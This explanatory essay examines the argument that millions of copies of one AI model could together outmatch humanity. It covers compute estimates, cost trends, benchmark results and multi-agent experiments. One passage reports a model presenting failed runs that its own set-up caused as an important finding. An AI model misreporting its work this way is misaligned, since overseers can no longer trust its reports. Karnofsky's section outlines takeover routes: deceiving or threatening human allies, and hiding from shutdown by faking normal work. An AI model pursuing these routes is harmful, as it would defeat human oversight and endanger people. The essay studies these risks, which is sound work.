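# Many copies of one AI model as a form of collective superintelligence

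## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Collective superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman and Dario Amodei have each argued that AI could reach that level through copying. Once a company has trained a model that does a skilled person's work, it can run a great many copies at the same time. Together, the copies could outmatch any human organisation, and perhaps humanity, even if none were much cleverer than a person. The three versions of the argument differ on how able each copy would be and what the copies would do.

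### Copies, training and running

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Training is the one-off computation that sets those numbers. Running the model, also called inference, is the computation it uses each time it reads and writes text. It processes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Engineers measure both kinds of computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. A copy is one running session of the trained model. All copies share the same parameters, but each can work on something different.

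Two features of this arrangement matter for the argument. First, a copy does not need to be trained again. In a 2024 interview for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, said that every human needs years of education before doing skilled work, whereas a computer can copy a trained model in full. Second, training a model costs far more than running it. Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compares what Microsoft spent on developing Windows with what it costs one person to run it. When training ends, whoever owns the computers that trained the model therefore has enough hardware to run many copies of it at once.

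### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry, he defines the collective form as a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, performs far better than any current thinking system across many very general fields. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, compares these forms to the ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

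The three forms suit different tasks. A collective does best on jobs that split into parts many workers can do in parallel, and adding minds or organising them better can strengthen it. Splitting a job has drawbacks, though. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the Internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them would alone. The forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the range of tasks a system can do as it stands. He takes their indirect reach to be the same, because each form could eventually build the others. For example, a large enough collective of ordinary minds could do the research that produces a faster or better mind.

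AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to the collective form of superintelligence but do not qualify, because Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups. A firm that ran ten thousand competent copies of an AI model might still fall well short. The definition concerns only performance. Bostrom notes that a society with more collective intelligence need not be better off, or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right.

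### The four premises

The versions by Karnofsky, Shulman and Amodei share a skeleton:

1. An AI can do skilled human work.
2. Its owner can run very many copies of it at once.
3. Those copies achieve far more together than one copy achieves alone.
4. The outcome depends mainly on the amount of thinking that goes into it.

The argument's conclusion is that a large enough population of copies could outmatch any human organisation, and perhaps all of humanity, even if no copy is much cleverer than a person.

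Premises 1 and 2 are linked, because the number of copies means little unless we know what each copy can do. The usual benchmark is human-level AI, which can do roughly any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. If an AI falls short of that, we can still count worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the work of one full-time person, on the tasks the AI can do.

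Premise 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the copies do separate jobs and their output adds up. On the strong reading, they work together on a single hard problem and solve what one copy could not. The strong reading is harder to establish, partly because copies with the same parameters tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions (correlated errors), so adding copies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Premise 4 would be weakened by a bottleneck, which is an input other than thinking, such as experiments, chips or permits, that limits progress even when thinking is plentiful.

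None of the four premises is about the copies' goals, so anyone who uses the argument to warn of an AI takeover must also assume that the copies share a goal and act on it together.

### Karnofsky: outnumbered by equals

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the Cold Takes post he argues that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Bostrom and others had already argued for something similar by imagining a system with "cognitive superpowers", so far beyond human ability that it could invent decisive weapons, hack into software across the world and out-plan any opponent. Karnofsky does not reject that argument, but he thinks the danger would exist even without such superpowers. He assumes AIs with roughly human abilities and asks how many of them there would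 be.

Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. This starting population could do the work of scientists, software engineers and traders, and use its earnings to buy or rent more hardware. Some copies could research ways to get more out of each chip, which would make room for still more copies. Karnofsky thinks this could soon lead to a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

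Karnofsky asks us to imagine another planet with a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people, comparable in number with our own, who are trying to bring down civilisation and can act only through the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so should also worry about an equally large population of AIs without bodies. The comparison is mainly a response to the objection that software cannot hurt anyone. It works only if skilled agents acting remotely can gain physical power, and Karnofsky sketches how AIs might do so. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and have them rent property and servers. They could also operate robots and military equipment from a distance.

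Another objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some hardware that is safe from shutdown, for instance by faking signs of normal work on a company's own machines. A second objection is that there would be early warnings. He agrees that there probably would be, but he points out that civil wars also have warning signs, and that people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. A third is that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would hold one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate across owners.

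That last reply depends on his explicit assumption that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why they would for other posts. His conclusion is therefore about what a population of copies could do if it tried, and he doesn't estimate here how likely it is to try.

A year later, Karnofsky went further. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that no AI is ever smarter than a human. He preferred this version for a tactical reason. Some people doubt that being much smarter would help an AI very much in an unpredictable world, and they lose interest as soon as a debate turns to superintelligence, but they may still listen to an argument about the number of AIs. He also thought that the copies, if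 willing to help, might do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research within a few months.

### Shulman: computing power as a population of researchers

Shulman's version is about speed of growth, and it comes with numbers. In June 2023 he explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Suppose an AI worker can stand in for a human one. Then twice as many computers can run two instances of it, which can do two different jobs or work on two different design problems. A count of chips becomes, roughly, a count of researchers. And since those researchers can work on chips and on AI software, the population can help to enlarge itself. The loop runs like this:

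1. People design chips and write AI software. They use computers to do it, but for firms such as the chip designer Nvidia, computer time is not the main cost.
2. AI takes over part of the work. Shulman puts the important moment well before human-level AI, at the point where AI help raises researchers' output by 50 or 100 percent.
3. The enlarged workforce finds improvements sooner. Software leads at first, because a better algorithm can go straight onto every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards.
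4. With better chips and better software, the same budget runs more AI researchers, or trains more capable ones.
5. Those researchers look for the next improvements, and the cycle repeats.

Whether the cycle speeds up or peters out depends on how fast research gets harder. Shulman takes his evidence from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Over the period covered by its computing data, the operations per second that a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold, while the research workforce needed to keep this up grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of compute for a little over four doublings of labour, which gives his figure of four to five doublings of compute for each doubling of labour. Patel offered yearly rates from the same paper, 35 percent growth in transistor density and 7 percent growth in researchers, which give about 4.4 doublings of density for each doubling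 of researchers.

Some economists read such figures as bad news, since it took 18 times as many people to keep up the same pace. But if the researchers are AIs, each doubling of compute also doubles the workforce, while raising the labour needed for the next doubling by only about 16 percent. Each doubling would then take about 58 percent as long as the one before, so if one took 12 months, the next two would take about 7 and 4. This idealised calculation assumes that AIs do all the research, that twice as many researchers finish in half the time, and that each improvement is in use immediately. Shulman himself states the main caveat, which is that if progress needs other inputs too, those eventually become the bottleneck. He also thought in 2023 that the ratio for hardware had probably fallen somewhat, as chips approached physical limits.

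The 80,000 Hours introduction to the 2024 interview describes a supply of outstanding AI researchers that quickly grows from 10,000 to 10 million or more. In the 2023 conversation, Shulman spoke of a workforce growing from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. He reached that figure by assuming that factories make tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year and that each chip runs software as efficient as a human brain. Each AI worker could run all 168 hours of the week, about four times a human's hours, at the level of the best specialists, and he estimated that it would be worth 40 or more existing workers. Both figures are illustrations, and they differ by a factor of ten or more, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how many workers one chip is worth.

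An obvious objection to treating computing power as population is that the world's computing power has grown enormously for decades without speeding up economic growth in rich countries. Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Shulman in 2024. Shulman answered that doubling the number of people in a country tends, after a while, to at least double its output, because people can do every kind of job. Computers, he said, had so far been able to do only a narrow set of tasks, which limited the value of extra computing power. He estimated that each doubling of compute had brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and he expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI becomes able to replace workers in every kind of job. The reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on premise 1. Unless the copies can do nearly everything, extra computing power will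 again fail to speed up growth.

Shulman's argument does not require a mind beyond the human range. Wiblin asked whether the transformation could come "just through sheer force of numbers", and Shulman agreed that it could, with any superhuman insight as a bonus. He thinks the world economy could come to double every few months, and that a country a year or two ahead in the process might be able to disarm its rivals with almost no casualties. He considers an AI takeover a serious risk, though not the most likely outcome.

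### Amodei: a country of geniuses

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He defined what he calls "powerful AI" in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated the definition word for word in January 2026, when Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned from the benefits of such a system to its dangers. It has six parts:

- The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
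- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and access to the Internet.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carry them out by itself, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances of it, and each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may hold it up.
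- The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular kinds of work.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he used the idea to describe what AI might do for biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace, and discussed what intelligence alone cannot speed up. In his 2026 essay he considers how the same country would look to a national security adviser. He imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. At that rate, they would do as much thinking as 500 million such people working at ordinary speed.

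Amodei thinks the adviser should worry that the country might be hostile, that it might obey anyone, including terrorists, or that a dictator or rogue company might own it and use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work and change the world faster than societies can adjust. Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. For him, the real question is whether it would, and he rejects the claim that it inevitably would. Karnofsky had assumed that choice for the sake of argument.

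Amodei gives early dates for powerful AI. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which, read literally, means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power on them. Amodei runs a company that sells such models, and that January he had acknowledged that powerful AI could be considerably further off.

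### How the versions differ

These versions of the argument assume increasingly capable copies. Karnofsky's copies are as capable as humans. Shulman's at least match the best human specialists, work tirelessly, and have more education than a human could get in a lifetime. Amodei's are smarter than Nobel laureates and also faster than humans. In Bostrom's terms, Karnofsky describes a purely collective superintelligence, while Amodei's country is also superior in speed and quality. If Amodei's country outmatched humanity, it would be unclear how much of that was due to copying. Karnofsky's version and Shulman's minimum case are the clearest tests of whether numbers alone would be enough.

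They also view the population of copies differently. Karnofsky treats it mainly as a possible enemy, and at best as a workforce for making AI safe. Shulman treats it first as a source of research and industrial output, which then creates a danger of concentrated power. Amodei has written one long essay on the benefits and another on the dangers. The three are not independent sources. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion in the Cold Takes post, and Shulman has advised the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky also discloses that he is married to the president of Amodei's company.

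Each argument therefore depends most on a different premise. Karnofsky's depends most on premise 2, because it compares the total number and resources of AIs with those of humans. He gets premise 3 by assuming that the copies coordinate. Shulman's depends most on a narrow form of premise 4, that research labour is what limits progress in chips and software. If it isn't, the loop stalls however many researchers it produces. Amodei's depends most on premise 1, because most of his definition describes what a single copy can do. Copies that capable would still be a concern if there were far fewer than his 50 million.

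## How many copies could be run, and how good would each be?

We can estimate how many copies of a model a company could run at once by dividing the company's computing power by the amount one copy uses. Both numbers are uncertain, and published estimates range from a few hundred thousand copies to hundreds of millions.

### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a footnote to the Cold Takes post. He adapted its two inputs from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological systems such as the human brain. The sum goes like this:

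1. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy of it takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16, so the training budget would run one copy for 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. The budget therefore buys about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running day and night for one year.

That is more than a thousand times as many workers as Google or Intel employed when Karnofsky wrote, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky wanted a scenario in which AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036, so he set the compute needed to run each copy at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and chose an amount of training compute towards the lower end of what she thought might be necessary. He says her central assumptions would give even more copies.

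### The objection from training data

A commenter on the post was suspicious of the gap between training and running costs, and checked it by counting tokens. The commenter's rule was that if you spend as much on running a model as you spent on training it, you get about as much text out as you put in. A standard approximation for language models gives a slightly more generous answer. Take a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

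1. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Running it therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token.
2. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about another 4N per token. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND.
3. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. The training budget buys three times as many tokens as there were in the training text.

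The number of copies that could be run with the compute used for training depends on the amount of training text, not on the model's size (N). A bigger model takes more compute to train, but it also takes proportionally more to run.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens. The same budget would then generate 90 trillion tokens when running the model. How many workers that represents depends on how many tokens make up a day's work, which the research group Epoch AI estimates in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 90 trillion tokens equal about a million person-years. But an AI may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take people an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. At those rates, 90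 trillion tokens equal only 30,000 to 300,000 person-years.

This is far below Karnofsky's 300 million mainly because his inputs imply an enormous amount of training data. A worker who processes 240,000 tokens in eight hours averages about eight tokens a second, so 10^16 seconds of work is about 8 × 10^16 tokens. By the 3D rule, the developer would have to train the model on nearly 3 × 10^16 tokens, about 900 times the 30 trillion in the example. As the commenter understood Cotra's framework, the gap between the computing power needed to train a model and the computing power needed to run it keeps growing as models become more capable. The commenter expected the gap to level off because developers would run short of text before they ran short of computing power. They would then build larger models on the same data, and the computing power used for training would be enough to produce better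 tokens but no more of them.

The commenter still came to agree with most of Karnofsky's argument, since even one more Internet's worth of text would matter a great deal if a human-level mind wrote it. The commenter also cautioned that techniques that change how much compute a model needs to run could raise or lower the estimate tenfold, and that the limit might not hold if developers turned to synthetic data or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning. It adds to the compute used in training, and so to the number of tokens that the same amount of compute could generate, but the resulting models also tend to write more tokens per task.

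Earlier forecasters differed over the same assumptions. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computers used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it. He expected ten times as many copies with each new generation, because he assumed that each generation would have ten times as much training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested in 2024 that there might be 100 million human-equivalents, assuming efficiency gains would keep the cost per token roughly flat as models improved. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, running on 6 percent of one company's computing power.

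### Counting the hardware

A training budget is a convenient yardstick, but companies own more hardware than one training run uses up, and they keep it running. In October 2025, Epoch AI therefore started from the computers that OpenAI was already using to serve its customers. It estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways:

- **From hardware.** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running models. After allowing for the fact that chips spend much of their time waiting for data, Epoch put their useful output at about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
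- **From usage.** ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again for business customers who use the model through their own software, that makes about 20 trillion.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's volume at about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by the human rate of 240,000 tokens a day gives 80 million workers, while using GPT-5's rate on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any view about the argument. Still, 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. It is also far above the 30,000 to 300,000 person-years in the token example, because at 19 trillion tokens a day OpenAI would use up the example's whole training budget in about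 five days.

Karnofsky's total is large because he assumes a large amount of training compute. OpenAI's 2025 computers, at 10^25 FLOP a day, would have needed about 270 years to perform his 10^30 FLOP. His estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, 10^14 FLOP per second, isn't especially optimistic. At that rate, the same computers could run only about a million workers, fewer than Epoch's 7 million.

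A year later, Epoch made a different kind of estimate, of how many copies the whole world could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many of those chips manufacturers can make. They used the amount of memory that suppliers should ship from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many advanced chips the industry could build, then multiplied that by the number of agents (copies) each chip could run.

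Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once using the best models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which Stewart (2026) treats as the upper bound in *The Epoch Brief*.

The 2025 figure of 7 million is for one company, while the 2026 figure covers three years of chip production for every company in the world, so the difference between them is not a hundredfold increase in one year. The methods also differ. In 2025 Epoch asked how many tokens it takes to do a day's work, whereas Li and Bye compare only hours, without adjusting for the speed or quality of the work. Data centre construction could also delay when all of these chips are running.

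The share of computing power that one owner controls matters more to the argument about copies than the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company with a tenth of the chips in the 2026 estimate could run 3 to 17 million agents at the frontier if it used every chip to run them. Together they would work as many hours as 14 to 70 million human workers. That is roughly comparable to the 50 million in Amodei's imagined country, though his are geniuses who think ten times as fast as humans, and well short of Karnofsky's several hundred million.

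In practice, a company would also have to take those chips away from its customers and from training its next model. Li and Bye worry that there may be too little demand for so many agents, but Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If he is right, a company that kept a large workforce of copies for itself would give up a lot of revenue.

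Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The growth rates differ because running agents depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, any estimate of how many copies could be run would be too low by a factor of about 20 after two years.

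### What if the first human-level copies are expensive?

All these estimates use running costs equal or close to those of existing models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that the first human-level AIs may be expensive to run, a point he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Current models do better when they reason for longer before answering, and the first AI to match a skilled person might manage it only by reasoning at enormous length on each task. There would then be few such AIs, even if ordinary chatbots were cheap and plentiful.

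If the first such system needs 100 million tokens to do a day's work, instead of the 0.8 to 8 million that GPT-5 used, the 19 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI could produce in 2025 would support only 190,000 workers. Karnofsky's picture of a huge population available as soon as training ends would then be wrong, and Shulman's feedback loop would start more slowly.

How long the shortage would last depends on how fast the cost of a given level of performance falls once some model has reached it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. This tests the objection well because the cost of answering a question includes all the reasoning behind the answer.

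One analysis found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a fall of about 700-fold. Prices fell fastest when a level of performance was new, by 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a 5- to 10-fold fall per year.

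At 13-fold per year, the budget that runs 190,000 expensive workers in the example would run about 2.5 million after one year. So the objection looks right about the first months but much weaker after a year or two. In absolute terms, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, where the engineer might cost $50 to $100. By that estimate, long reasoning had not made GPT-5 more expensive than a person on the tasks it could do.

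The delay may be longer than the price data imply, partly because prices can differ from costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium when a level of performance is new and then lose it to competition, which would make prices fall faster than the computation needed. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that investors' money may also be subsidising low prices. Another reader argued that finished work needs retries, checks and a person's approval as well as answers, and that the total cost probably falls more slowly.

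The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related worry, that reinforcement learning makes models more expensive to run. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that it does, but thought Ord had greatly underestimated how fast costs fall. They can both be right, because the best current model can stay expensive while last year's best becomes cheap. Gundlach and colleagues report that much recent progress on benchmarks came only from using more expensive models, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. A company can therefore usually choose between running a few copies of its best model and many more copies of a slightly less able one.

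### How good is each copy?

So far, the number of copies looks like the easier part of the argument. Epoch AI said its figure of 7 million worker-equivalents did not mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs, because AI could not yet do every task in them. If no copy can do a task to the required standard, having 7 million copies doesn't help much unless working together makes them better at it.

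In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October trial, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand a task over only if the output met all of them, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

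The failures were mostly errors of judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as an important finding about the models, when its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

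In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard. The standard is strict, since work can fall short of it and still save someone time, and the tasks all came from a single research organisation. But it is close to what the argument needs, because copies working without human help have nobody to correct their mistakes.

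The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

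That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but the best model still falls short of the professional on most projects. No tested model yet meets the human-level standard that premise 1 requires. Some experienced users think the gap is small. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

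These gaps limit how many copies are useful, as well as how good each one is. When a person has to find and fix the mistakes in each piece of work, the number of available reviewers limits how much work the copies can usefully do. For example, if one reviewer could keep up with 50 worker-equivalents, 7 million worker-equivalents would need 140,000 reviewers.

The limit can disappear suddenly for a particular task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Copies need no separate training, so on the day one copy could make charts competently, anyone with enough chips could have run a million that could.

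## Do many copies achieve more than one?

The strong reading of premise 3 is that copies working together can solve a problem one copy could not. Whether this is true depends on how the copies combine their efforts. They can divide the work, attempt the same problem repeatedly, or pool their judgements. Each method requires the task to have different properties.

### Dividing the work

Copies can divide a job only if it splits into parts that don't have to wait for one another. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of copies can finish the job more than ten times as fast as one copy.

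*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were set to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, without anyone actively directing them. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file that named it, so that no other copy would take it. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each copy could pick a different one.

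Running 16 copies stopped helping when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system with the new compiler. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler, GCC, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for a random selection, so that each copy could look for bugs in different files.

The finished compiler can build Linux, but its code is less efficient than the code GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. In a review quoted by Simon Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a working compiler, but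 not one that could handle any large real project. So the quality of each copy seems to have limited what they could build, and the number of copies seems to have affected how quickly they reached that limit. Carlini did not test this by giving a single copy the same total amount of work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with teams organised in four ways: agents working separately, agents under a leader, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of leadership and debate. The tools, instructions and total computing budget were the same across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The changes below are relative to one agent's success rate and range from the worst form of team to the best.

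| Benchmark | Kind of work | One agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

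The financial work was easy to divide. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and a leader combined their findings. PlanCraft asks an agent to make an object in the game Minecraft, which takes a few steps in a fixed order. Teams divided this into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and making the object, although the first two steps took a single agent almost no effort. The teams used their budget on messages instead of the task.

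Using a team lowered performance by 0.3 percent on average across all six benchmarks. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could succeed about 45 percent of the time alone. Both results are evidence against the idea that teams are inherently better. They are weaker evidence against the argument about copies, because each attempt was limited to about 4,800 tokens. Someone who owned millions of copies would be adding computing power rather than dividing a fixed amount, and could reserve large teams for problems that one copy usually fails.

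Performance can improve when extra agents also use more tokens, as in a research system that Anthropic described in June 2025. A lead agent gives parts of a question to other agents, which search at the same time. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more reading and thinking, which extra copies make possible in a short time, rather than from teamwork itself.

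Coordination also takes more computation in larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. This finding is about token use, not the quality of the applications. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that total reasoning steps grew faster than the number of agents. On a fixed computing budget, this left each agent too little for its own reasoning in teams of more than three or four.

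### Repeated attempts

Copies can also try the same problem separately, in the hope that one of them succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, 500 attempts give a 99 percent chance that at least one is right. The same calculation doesn't apply to a model that solves 1 percent of a set of problems, because it may solve a few of them every time and the rest never. In that case, 500 attempts at each problem would solve no more than one attempt would.

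The owner must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. If 1 percent of attempts are right, and a checking program accepts all of those but also 1 percent of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Carlini found that his tests had to be nearly perfect, or the copies would solve the wrong problem. Mathematics suits this method unusually well, because a computer can check proofs written in the programming language Lean.

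The largest team with published figures here worked on such a problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an unreleased model had proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The work went like this:

1. OpenAI divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of several famous problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof that fluid motion always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down.
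2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction.
3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. The groups explored different approaches. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to collect their most useful findings and pass them between groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

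The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens for a person's day of thinking, that is about 540,000 days of a person's thought in less than four days. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so most of their effort went into working rather than talking to each other.

This is strong evidence that thousands of copies can work usefully on one hard problem, but it doesn't show how many were needed. OpenAI gave no result for a single copy working alone on Navier–Stokes. The model was also much more capable than the ones OpenAI had released, so some of the success was due to the quality of each copy.

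### Pooling judgements

Many questions have no quick check, such as whether a research plan is promising. Copies can then each give an opinion and take a vote or an average. This helps only if their errors differ. Suppose that n copies each make an estimate, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. Averaging the estimates reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

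n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A million copies count as a million opinions if the correlation r is zero, and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.2, they count as about five, and a thousand copies would do almost as well. The number of opinions they count as can't exceed 1/r however many copies there are, so halving r raises that number far more than adding another million copies.

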